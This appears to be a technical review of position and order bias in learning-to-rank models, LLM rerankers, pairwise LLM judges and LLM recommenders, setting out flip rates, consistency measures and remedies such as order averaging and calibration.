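Clicks reveal only the product of visibility and relevance, so the algorithm needs some way to separate them. Write oᵢ for the true visibility of place i, rᵢ for the average relevance of the documents shown there, and gᵢ and fᵢ for the two models' estimates. Simplifying the averages over queries, training settles where

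g₁/gᵢ = (o₁/oᵢ) × (r₁/rᵢ) / (f₁/fᵢ).

If the ranker estimates relevance correctly, the last two ratios cancel and the visibility estimate is correct too. But if the ranker doubles its relevance estimate for whatever is in first place, the visibility model halves its estimate of first place's relative visibility, and the product of the two estimates fits the clicks as well as before. A ranker that can infer a document's position can therefore include part of the position effect in its relevance estimates.

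### What the click analysis proves

Yang, Fang and colleagues argue that DLA reaches correct estimates if and only if the ranker is equivariant. They call this property permutation invariance, but their definition matches this report's definition of equivariance.

For the "only if" direction, they assume that the visibility estimates are correct for every arrangement of the documents. Moving a document does not change its relevance, so the ratio between any two documents' scores must be the same in every arrangement. Because the scores in each list add up to 1, each document's score must also be the same in every arrangement, as equivariance requires.

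This argument draws a conclusion about every list from a convergence condition that concerns only averages over many queries. A scorer whose dependence on order cancels out on average could satisfy the condition without being equivariant.

For the "if" direction, they argue that training can estimate the ranker and the visibility model separately, because an equivariant ranker cannot depend on position and the visibility model receives only position. An earlier proof for DLA then guarantees convergence. This assumes that the documents' features do not reveal their positions. A rank attached as a feature would reveal them if it came from the ranking that users saw when they clicked. A scorer with that feature would pass every shuffle test but could still learn the position effect as if it were relevance. Attaching the rank as a feature works with human relevance grades but can therefore fail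 with clicks.

To test the theory, they simulated clicks on two benchmarks, using visibility values from eye-tracking studies. A weak ranker trained on 1% of the labelled data produced the lists that the simulated users saw. DLCM read these lists in their original order, in reverse or at random. The "visibility error" below is the mean squared error of the estimated correction weights:

| Ranker | Yahoo: nDCG@10 | Yahoo: visibility error | Istella-S: nDCG@10 | Istella-S: visibility error |
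|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLCM, original order | 0.756 | 9.31 | 0.707 | 16.1 |
| DLCM, reversed | 0.739 | 7.40 | 0.695 | 17.5 |
| DLCM, random order | 0.752 | 0.015 | 0.710 | 0.023 |
| SetRank | 0.762 | 0.097 | 0.721 | 0.135 |
| Pointwise network | 0.760 | 0.048 | 0.716 | 0.033 |
| Pointwise network, uncorrected clicks | 0.740 | n/a | 0.700 | n/a |

As the theory predicts, visibility estimates were far off when DLCM had access to the displayed order, and close to the true values for SetRank and the pointwise network. The effect on ranking quality was much smaller. On Yahoo, DLCM in the original order scored only 0.006 below SetRank and well above the network trained on uncorrected clicks.

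DLCM with random input order gave the most accurate visibility estimates of all, even though its architecture is not equivariant. Random order carries no information about where a document appeared on the page, so the network could not learn the position effect from it. Access to the displayed order harmed the estimates, and an equivariant architecture is one way of removing that access. However, DLCM with random order still ranked documents slightly worse than the pointwise network did. Yang, Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because the last documents it read, which influence its state most, were now arbitrary.

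SetRank's lead over the pointwise network was statistically significant but small, at 0.002 on Yahoo and 0.005 on Istella-S. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the click model assumes, so the experiment does not test whether real users are more likely to click a result because it comes first, even after noticing the others.

### ResRank and the order of a keyword search

Language-model rerankers again depend on first-stage order, this time as a side effect of their architecture. *ResRank*, which researchers at Alibaba published in April 2026, describes a reranker that compresses each passage into one vector. It feeds 100 of these vectors to a language model with causal attention, in the order ranked by BM25, a keyword-search formula. The reranker then combines the model's representation of each passage with the passage's original vector, and scores the passage by how similar the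 result is to a summary vector at the end of the prompt.

The test with reordered input covered eight datasets from BEIR. The table gives the average nDCG@10 and three of the individual results, next to BM25 without any reranking:

| Dataset | BM25 alone | ResRank, BM25 order | ResRank, random | ResRank, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 0.4380 | 0.5440 | 0.5164 | 0.4816 |
| Touché (arguments) | 0.4422 | 0.3948 | 0.3423 | 0.2646 |
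| Signal (tweets) | 0.3305 | 0.3527 | 0.2769 | 0.2318 |
| Covid (research papers) | 0.5947 | 0.8409 | 0.8699 | 0.8260 |

On average, ResRank improved on BM25 by 0.106, and putting the list in random order reduced that gain by 0.028, about a quarter. ResRank still outperformed BM25 when the list was reversed, so most of its ability does not depend on the order.

The effect of input order varied widely across datasets. Reversing the list hurt most on Touché and Signal, where BM25 is about as good as ResRank or better. On Covid, where ResRank improved on BM25 by far the most, it did better with the candidates in random order than in BM25's order. This would roughly be expected if ResRank's ranking partly follows BM25's, which helps where BM25 is strong. One exception is DBPedia, where ResRank was far better than BM25 but still lost 0.080 when the list was reversed.

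The paper attributes the sensitivity to causal attention and argues in defence that first-stage lists arrive roughly sorted. The averages support this defence for BM25, but the Covid result shows that another order can work better than the first-stage one. It is also unclear whether ResRank has learned to use BM25's order as evidence or simply favours early positions, since either would help on a sorted list. An engineer could distinguish the two by attaching the BM25 rank to each passage and training with shuffled input, as SetRank's design suggests. If the reranker then did as well in any order as it now does in BM25's, it would no longer need a sorted list.

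## Language-model judges asked to compare two answers

A language-model judge often receives a question and two answers, and returns the better answer or, in some designs, a tie. Developers use these verdicts to compare chatbots and to select training data for new ones. Two answers have only two possible orders, so the swap test covers every order by running each pair twice. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes.

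### An early demonstration

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared the chatbot Vicuna-13B with two others on 80 questions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT acted as judges and scored both answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its scores. Wang and colleagues then swapped the answers and asked again:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
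|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna lost almost every comparison with ChatGPT when its answer came first and won most of them when it came second. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer. ChatGPT's flip rate for the same pairs fell from 82.5% to 50% when it had to name the better answer instead of scoring both.

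To reduce the effect of order, Wang and colleagues had each model judge both orders and averaged each answer's scores. They also prompted the model to explain its judgment before scoring, and sampled several responses. Three of the researchers judged the 80 comparisons by hand, and their majority verdict served as the reference. GPT-4 agreed with it 52.7% of the time under the original prompt, 60.9% with six explained judgments without balancing the order, and 62.5% with three in each order. For ChatGPT the figures were 44.4%, 55.6% and 58.7%.

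At the same cost, balancing the order of the answers added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, a difference of one to three questions out of 80. Most of the improvement came from the explanations and the repeated sampling.

### When a swap changes the verdict

A simple model shows why GPT-4 changed 37 verdicts against one opponent and only four against the other. Let m be the judge's estimate, based on content alone, of how much better answer A is than answer B, which is negative if the judge rates B higher. Let b be the bonus the judge adds to whichever answer comes first, which is negative if it favours the second. A's lead is then m + b when A comes first and m − b when B comes first.

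The judge picks A if A's lead is positive and B if it is negative. The verdict therefore flips exactly when the two leads have opposite signs, which means that their product is negative:

(m + b)(m − b) = m² − b² < 0, or |m| < |b|.

If a judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to the score of the first answer, and answer A would otherwise lead B by 0.3, then A leads by 0.8 when it comes first and trails by 0.2 when it comes second, so the verdict flips. If A's margin without the bonus is 0.7, it leads by 1.2 or 0.2 and wins in both orders. If the margin equals the bonus, the answers tie when A comes second.

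The flip rate is the share of pairs whose margin is smaller in absolute value than the bonus. If the bonus is 0.5 and margins are spread evenly between −2 and 2, a quarter of the verdicts flip. If the same judge compares two chatbots that are more alike, with margins spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of them flip. A flip rate measured on one set of answers can't be carried over to another, because it depends on the answers as well as the judge.

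A judge that grades its verdicts lets a tester estimate both quantities. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2, for a first answer that is much better, to −2, for a second answer that is much better. If v₁ is the verdict with A first and v₂ the verdict with B first, then

v₁ = m + b and v₂ = −m + b, so m = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

A judge that calls the answer shown first slightly better in both orders gives +1 and +1, so m is 0 and b is 1. Over 500 comparisons with a fixed reference answer, a DeepSeek judge had an average b of −0.33, a small preference for the second slot. The estimate is less reliable near the ends of the scale, where a verdict can't become more extreme.

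Giving the judge the same answer twice is a shortcut that can miss a bias a swap would reveal. The margin is then zero, so any preference for a slot should decide the verdict, but the same DeepSeek judge declared a tie in 95.8% of 4,000 such comparisons. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) always declared a tie, although all of them had a strong position bias on ordinary pairs. A judge may detect that the two texts are identical, or its scale may round a small lead to a tie.

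### Close pairs and distant pairs

If the model is right, flips should be concentrated among pairs of similar quality. Wang and colleagues saw this with GPT-4, whose verdicts depended strongly on order when the two scores differed by at most one point and were fairly stable when they differed by three or more. Shi and colleagues studied the question more thoroughly in *Judging the Judges* (2025). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues found order affects pairs close in quality far more than distant ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same summary of their result and adds that the bias depends on the task.

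Brocai and Becker tested the relationship again, with human ratings as the measure of quality. Six models compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Each pair ran in both orders. The table gives some of the flip rates, with separate figures for the quarter of pairs that humans rated closest and the quarter they rated furthest apart:

| Judge and texts | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Flips that favour the first slot |
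|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 20% | 34% | 4% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 27% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, school texts | 22% | 28% | 10% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B, school texts | 24% | 43% | 4% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-4B, school texts | 78% | 91% | 54% | 100% |

The closest pairs flipped more often than the furthest for all six judges on both sets of texts. This supports the model's main prediction, but a single fixed bonus is too simple to explain the last column. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot on the school texts and the second on the essays, so b must depend on the task as well as the judge. GPT-5.4-nano's flips went in both directions on the same task. A constant bonus would push them all the same way, so its bonus must vary between pairs, or some of its flips must be random.

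Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when many verdicts go into one ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

If the two texts' strengths differ by Δ, the log probabilities of the two outcomes differ by |Δ|. When the texts are nearly equal in strength, the reversed verdict is about as probable as the original, and such reversals average out over many comparisons. A reversal is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake when the texts differ greatly in strength.

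Brocai and Becker's results fit this argument. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B flipped 78% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4-nano flipped 22%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text type, stability on the quarter of pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. Stability on all pairs correlated with accuracy at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but they acknowledge that twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

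The argument also applies only to rankings that combine many comparisons. If a job interview depends on a single comparison, there are no others to average out the error. If the judge's choice flips when the two applicants are swapped, their order determined who got the interview.

### First-slot wins, flips and accuracy

Some studies report how often the first answer wins instead of how often the verdict flips. These figures can be very different. Suppose that four judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, without ties, and that the better answer in each pair is known:

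| Judge | Right answer wins twice | Wrong answer wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | First-slot wins | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Q | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| R | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| S | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 40% |

Judge R changes 40 of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, but 20 of the changes favour the first slot and 20 the second, so the first answer wins half the time. A report that gave only first-slot wins would make R look as unbiased as P. Judge S never changes a verdict and is usually wrong. Accuracy doesn't distinguish P, Q and R, because a judge that changes its verdict on a pair is always right in one order and wrong in the other.

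If f₁ is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins twice and f₂ the share in which the second does, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂ and the share of first-slot wins is

1/2 + (f₁ − f₂)/2.

The share of first-slot wins can therefore differ from 50% by at most half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when all flips favour the same slot. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two separate measures used by Shi and colleagues. "Position consistency" is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins after the swap, and "preference fairness" measures how strongly a judge favours one slot.

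In Wang and colleagues' table, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to Alpaca's in 92.5% of comparisons, whether Vicuna's came first or second. Swapping the order changed four verdicts, but the changes cancelled out in the win rate.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and reported flip rates for 17 of them. They used MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that match the label, leaving out pairs that the humans called ties:

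| Judge | MT-Bench: accuracy | MT-Bench: flip rate | JudgeBench: accuracy | JudgeBench: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 95.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 11.4% | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 7.8% | 75.1% | 18.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 18.1% | 86.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 18.9% | 64.5% | 36.7% |
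| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 12.7% | 67.6% | 38.0% |

The best judges were far more stable than GPT-4 was in 2023, though they were tested on different answers. The average flip rate across the 17 judges was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A likely explanation, based on the margin model, is that the margin between two answers depends partly on the judge. It is wide when the judge can tell which answer is correct. Otherwise both answers are plausible to the judge, and their position determines which one it picks.

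Still, stability and accuracy did not always go together. GPT-4.1 and Minimax M2.7 were almost equally accurate on MT-Bench, but Minimax flipped more than twice as often. On JudgeBench, Minimax flipped more often than GPT-5.4 but was more accurate.

Norman and colleagues also list how far each judge's share of first-slot wins on MT-Bench is from one half. Minimax's share is only 0.020 away despite its flip rate of 18.1%, so its flips probably went in both directions, as Judge R's did. Some of the flips may have been random, because repeated runs of Minimax agreed with each other less than those of any other judge.

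For nine of the 17 judges, the listed distance is larger than the flip rate allows. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9%, for example, allows a distance of at most 0.095, but the listed value is 0.192. All nine would fit, to within 0.006, if the listed values were twice the distance that the paper defines. Keeping ties in the count could also push some of them over the limit. The flip rates are safer to rely on until the discrepancy is explained.

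Flip rates in other studies are often higher. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B on a sample of 1,120 pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. Their flip rates averaged 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%. That study also counts a change from a tie to a win as an error, which raises the rate. These numbers are hard to compare across studies because the judges, the closeness of the answers and the treatment of ties differ.

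*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that compare edited images, repeated some comparisons unchanged to measure random variation. The judge qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on repetition and 60.9% after the images were swapped, so most of the reversals after a swap came from the order. A judge with repeatable verdicts can still be sensitive to order. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, but it also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench.

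The direction of the flips still varies from judge to judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted them on pairs of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second slot both times for 68 pairs and the first slot both times for 38, so more than half of its flips cancelled out in the share of first-slot wins.

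### Choosing between two job applicants

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (preprint 2025), Rozado (2026) asked 22 language models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The CVs and job descriptions were synthetic and covered 70 professions.

The models chose the candidate with the woman's name in 56.9% of about 30,700 valid decisions. Most of the models also substantially favored whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

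Rozado swapped the names but left the CVs in place, so the experiment shows how often the first CV won but does not give a flip rate. To count flips, a tester would have to move each CV together with its name. In this design, position bias can also hide gender bias. A model that always chose the first CV would pick the man's name once and the woman's name once for every pair, so it would appear neutral between men and women. The 56.9% may therefore understate how much the names mattered in cases where position did not determine the choice.

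In a further experiment, Rozado replaced the names with labels, "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, and this time swapped the candidates' positions. Several models slightly favoured "Candidate A". When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models selected men and women equally often. The label had an effect separate from the effect of position, as with the multiple-choice questions described earlier.

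When the models rated each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, the women's advantage was negligible. The margin model can also account for this difference between ratings and forced choices, because a forced choice between two equally qualified candidates turns even a tiny bonus for a name or a slot into a win.

### Calling a flipped pair a tie

A common remedy is to accept a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders, and to call every other pair a tie. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. A more lenient version also accepts a winner if the judge picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other.

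Because the rule always uses both orders, it makes any judge's final verdict independent of order, apart from random noise. A judge that always picks the first answer would still pass the swap test, since every pair would become a tie. The test is therefore informative only when applied to the judge's separate verdicts for each order.

Calling flipped pairs ties also discards real preferences. With a margin of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5, the judge considers A better, but the rule records a tie. Averaging A's two leads gives

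((m + b) + (m − b)) / 2 = m,

which removes the bonus and keeps the margin. Wang and colleagues' method of averaging scores has this advantage, but it requires a judge that returns scores or graded verdicts. It also leaves in place any preference that moves with the answer, such as one for longer texts.

Discarding flipped pairs can also make a judge look more accurate. Judge Q in the table of 100 pairs is right whenever its two verdicts agree, so its accuracy on the remaining 60 pairs is 100%. Judge P has no flipped pairs to discard and stays at 80%, although both judges gave the same number of right verdicts. Any report of accuracy on the remaining pairs should therefore include the share of pairs discarded.

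Brocai and Becker interpret flips on very close pairs as "too close to score", and a tie is a reasonable verdict for those pairs. But Gemma-3-4B flipped 54% of the school-text pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart. Ties are less reasonable for these pairs because they would reflect how strongly the judge favors one position, not how similar the texts are.

Like a scorer that gives every candidate the same grade, a judge that declares every pair a tie would pass the test perfectly. It would also meet the stricter standard for ties in *LLMAdBench* and correctly call two identical answers equal. To detect such a judge, a tester has to count its ties and include pairs in which one answer is known to be better, where its accuracy would be zero.

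## Film and book recommendations under twenty candidate orders

Two answers have only two possible orders, so a single swap covers both, but a list of 25 films has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders, and two rankings of it can differ in many places besides the top. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) put each user's candidates in 20 random orders and measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed. They tested plain language models and three methods meant to reduce the effect of order.

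The data came from MovieLens-32M, a collection of film ratings, and from Amazon Books. For each user, a conventional recommender called LightGCN supplied its top 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and a language model reranked them with the user's history in the prompt. Every list contained at least one relevant candidate, taken from a later part of the user's record that was not in the prompt.

The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. All three use causal attention and positional encoding, so their scores can depend on input order. Bito and colleagues used them zero-shot, without training them for the task, and ranked the candidates by the probabilities the model assigned to their markers. This involves no random sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same ranking. Differences between a plain model's 20 rankings must come from the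 order of the candidates, or from the markers if these stay with the slots instead of moving with the candidates.

An earlier experiment in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) lacked this control. It used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which generated its rankings with some random sampling, so part of the disagreement may have been noise. Even so, using a larger model did not appear to eliminate sensitivity to candidate order. The average tau between two shuffles of the same films was 0.71 with ten candidates and 0.51 with 30.

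### Three measures of disagreement

Let q(i, j) be the share of the M = 20 rankings that place candidate i above candidate j. If candidate order had no effect, every q would be 0 or 1. The simplest of the three measures, listwise output consistency (LOC), is the average Kendall's tau over all 190 pairs of rankings.

Pairwise preference instability (PPI) describes how much the preference between two candidates varies with their places in the input. The tester divides the input into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and computes q separately for each combination of regions:

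PPI(i, j) = max q(i, j | b, b′) − min q(i, j | b, b′),

where i is in region b and j in region b′. Suppose that film A always ranks above film B when A is at the head and B in the tail, but only 40% of the time when they trade places, with the other combinations in between. The PPI of this pair is 0.6. Averaging over all pairs gives the PPI of the list.

Three regions make nine combinations, so each combination gets only about two of the 20 runs. PPI can then be high even if a pair's own positions have no influence. If B happens to rank above A in two of the 20 runs, those two runs will usually fall into different combinations and make up about half of the runs in each. The pair's PPI is then about 0.5, although q(A, B) is 0.9. PPI is useful for comparing methods tested with the same number of orders, but its absolute size means little.

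Global preference inconsistency (GPI) describes how badly the 20 rankings fit any single ranking. For a ranking σ, add up the share of runs that contradict it on each pair:

D(σ) = Σ q(j, i), over all pairs in which σ places i above j.

GPI is the smallest D(σ) that any ranking can reach, divided by the number of pairs. There are too many rankings of 25 candidates to try them all, so Bito and colleagues sort the candidates by how often they beat the others, then swap pairs until no swap reduces D(σ). This method may slightly overestimate GPI but never underestimates it.

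Suppose there are three candidates, and seven runs return ABC while three return CBA. The best single ranking is ABC, and 0.3 of the runs contradict it on each of the three pairs, so GPI is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.30. Now suppose three runs return ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. These majorities form a cycle that no ranking can satisfy. ABC ties for the best ranking, but a third of the runs contradict it on AB, a third on BC and two thirds on AC, so GPI is (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.44.

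GPI, the total that Bito and colleagues report, therefore combines plain disagreement with incoherence. Plain disagreement is the average of min(q, 1 − q), the size of the minority on each pair. It is 0.30 in the first example and 0.33 in the second. Subtracting it from GPI leaves 0 and 0.11, and only this remainder is evidence of a cycle.

This helps explain why GPI and tau ranked the methods in the same order in every setting. Two different runs disagree on a pair with probability 2q(1 − q) × M/(M − 1), so

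LOC = 1 − 4M/(M − 1) × (average of q(1 − q)).

Both q(1 − q) and min(q, 1 − q) are zero when all runs agree on a pair and largest when the runs split evenly, so GPI will usually rise when tau falls unless cycles are common. For Llama-3B's zero-shot rankings of 25 films, a tau of 0.636 implies a GPI between 0.096 and 0.173 if there are no cycles. The reported GPI of 0.115 is within that range, so the rankings may be unstable without being incoherent. The paper acknowledges that its measures are not meant to be statistically independent.

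### Exposure by input position

A further measure describes input positions instead of candidates. The top-k exposure of position p is the chance that whichever candidate stands there ends up in the first k places:

Eₖ(p) = P(candidate in top k | candidate at position p).

Shuffling gives every position the same mix of good and bad candidates, so a ranker that ignored order would give every position the same exposure. That exposure would be k/K for the top k of K candidates, or 5/25 = 0.2 for the top five of 25 films.

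On MovieLens, Llama-3B gave items in early positions less exposure than items in late ones. Most earlier studies found the opposite. *Beyond Utility* (2024), a comparison of recommenders, reports that language models usually favour items early in the list. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 performed significantly worse when the right item was among the last few of 20. A correction for position therefore has to be fitted to each model.

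### Averaging, repeated selection and calibration

Order averaging, which Bito and colleagues call bootstrapping, ranks the candidates several times, shuffling the list before each run, and merges the rankings. They used three shuffles and a Borda count, which gives first place in each ranking of K candidates K points, second place K − 1, and so on, then sorts the candidates by total. If three runs on the jaguar pages return ABCD, BACD and ACBD, then A has 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points, B has 9, C has 7 and D has 3, so the merged ranking is ABCD.

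Hou and colleagues had applied this method to recommendation in May 2023, also with three rounds. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a version called permutation self-consistency. They merged 20 rankings into the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with them. This is the Kemeny ranking, which also minimises D(σ) in the definition of GPI. They proved that the merged ranking converges to the true ranking as runs are added, if the errors are random enough that each pair is ordered correctly more often than incorrectly.

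For sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, merging the rankings raised the tau with the correct order from 0.640 to 0.752 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.835 to 0.896 for GPT-4. In a search test with 20 passages per query, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 0.609 to 0.649. RankVicuna, a reranker trained on data that included shuffled lists, improved little and sometimes got worse. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20.

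The second remedy, SGS, builds the ranking one place at a time. The model ranks the list, and the program records the top candidate, removes it from the list, reshuffles the rest and repeats. Bito and colleagues proposed this kind of repeated selection in 2025 under the name RISE. Ranking 25 candidates takes 25 passes, which must run one after another, whereas the passes for order averaging can run at the same time. Selecting several candidates per pass requires fewer passes but is less stable. In the 2025 experiment, selecting five films at a time instead of one from a list of 20 lowered the average tau from 0.75 to 0.67.

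STELLA, from Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*, starts by measuring the model's position bias. The program places a known right answer at each position in turn and records where the model's first choice stood. This gives a table T, in which T(a, b) is the probability that the first choice is at position b when the right answer is at position a. For a new list, every candidate starts with the same probability of being the right answer. If the model's first choice is at position y, the program updates each probability by Bayes' rule:

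new P(i) ∝ P(i) × T(position of i, y).

The method then shuffles the list and repeats the step up to ten times. It chooses the set of probabilities with the lowest entropy, meaning the one most concentrated on a few candidates. Bito and colleagues' adaptation for full rankings sorts all the candidates by these probabilities.

### Results for 25 candidates

The table gives the results for Llama-3B on lists of 25 MovieLens films. HR@5, the hit rate, is the share of lists with at least one relevant candidate in the top five.

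| Method | Passes per list | HR@5 | nDCG@5 | PPI | GPI | Tau (LOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 0.556 | 0.230 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Order averaging | 3 | 0.548 | 0.226 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
| SGS | 25 | 0.563 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |
| STELLA | up to 10 | 0.592 | 0.232 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |

Two zero-shot rankings of the same films ordered about 55 of the 300 pairs differently. Order averaging reduced this to 38 and SGS to 26, but STELLA raised it to 132. Two random rankings would differ on 150. STELLA's calibration also takes up to 18,750 extra runs (150 lists × 25 positions × 5 repeats), though only once per model and dataset.

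The methods ranked in the same order by tau with the other models and on the book lists. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, tau was 0.06 to 0.12 for STELLA, 0.58 to 0.70 for zero-shot ranking, 0.72 to 0.80 for order averaging and 0.76 to 0.83 for SGS. STELLA nevertheless had the highest HR@5 in all six.

Three shuffles can't make a ranking fully stable, because they help least with the closest pairs. Suppose a single run places A above B with probability 0.8. The majority of three independent runs places A above B with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so two merged rankings disagree on this pair less often than two single ones. If the probability is 0.5, the majority is as uncertain as a single run. A Borda count is not exactly a majority vote, but it has much the same limitation.

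The remedies also reintroduce randomness because all three shuffle the candidates internally. A second run on the same input could give a different ranking unless the program fixes the shuffles. Some of their remaining disagreement may therefore not be a permutation violation, and repeated runs without reordering would show how much. A program could even remove all variation by sorting the candidates by identifier and then always applying the same three shuffles. The merged list would be identical for every input order, although the model would be as sensitive to order as before.

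SGS is more stable than a single ranking, but it takes more computation and sometimes gives worse recommendations. In the 2025 study, its repeated selection placed 44% of the user's favourites in the top five on lists of 30 books, compared with 53% for a single ranking. On lists of 30 films it did better, with 50% against 43%.

### Equal exposure without stable rankings

On the MovieLens lists with Llama-3B, STELLA made the exposure curve much flatter, as SGS did, so candidates had similar chances of reaching the top five wherever they stood in the input. But STELLA's rankings agreed with each other far less than the plain model's, which exposure alone doesn't show.

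Exposure is averaged over many candidates and orders, so large changes can cancel out. For example, a program that returns a random ranking every time gives all positions equal exposure, but its average tau is zero.

A ranker with no randomness can also have equal exposure at every position while its choice depends on order. Suppose a ranker for A, B and C treats the input as a circle and gives first place to whichever candidate follows A. B wins in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and C wins in ACB, CBA and BAC. Each input position contains the winner in two of the six orders, so top-1 exposure is 1/3 everywhere, yet the choice between B and C depends entirely on the order. Equal exposure therefore doesn't rule out order dependence, although a difference in exposure too large to be chance proves it. Similarly, a language-model judge's first-slot wins can be balanced even when its flip rate is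 high.

The example also reveals a limit of balancing positions exactly. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models revise their beliefs, rotates the options of a multiple-choice question until each has occupied every position once. If position l adds a fixed amount δₗ to the probability of whatever stands there, the average for option i over all K rotations is

p(i) + (δ₁ + … + δ_K)/K = p(i).

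The offsets add up to zero, and so cancel, because the probabilities must add up to 1 with and without them. Three random shuffles do not guarantee that the offsets cancel, since one film may be near the end in all three. However, rotation leaves each candidate's neighbours unchanged. In the circular example, the ranker puts B first for every rotation of ABC and C first for every rotation of ACB, so averaging over rotations would not remove the dependence on order.

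Order averaging left some slope in the exposure curve, probably because the original order was one of the three it averaged over. If all three had been fresh shuffles, a candidate's position in the original input could not have affected its chances.

### How much of the list STELLA determines

STELLA's low tau may come partly from using it for a purpose its designers did not intend. Ma and colleagues tested it with ChatGPT and judged it by accuracy. On books, its accuracy was 32.4%, against an average of 29.2% for single runs and 26.5% for order averaging. They did not measure whether the whole ranking stayed the same under another input order.

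The update rule uses only the position of the model's first choice. If film F is never the first choice, its probability changes only through T(position of F, y), which depends on where the shuffles placed F and not on how the model ranked it against other films. In ten runs, at most ten of the 25 candidates can come first. The other 15 or more form at least 105 of the 300 pairs. If their order is effectively random, those pairs add nothing to tau on average, so tau can't exceed 195/300 = 0.65 even if every other pair is stable. If only four different candidates ever come first, the limit falls to 0.30.

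The lower ranks are only part of the explanation. Bito and colleagues report how well the top fives agree in the paper that introduces InvariRank, a reranker described later. For STELLA on MovieLens, agreement was 0.217 with Llama-3B and 0.205 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.666 and 0.541 for zero-shot ranking. If this is the share of candidates that two top fives have in common, random rankings of 25 films would score 0.20, and just one film that was always in the top five would raise that to 0.33. STELLA's top places were therefore almost as unstable as the rest.

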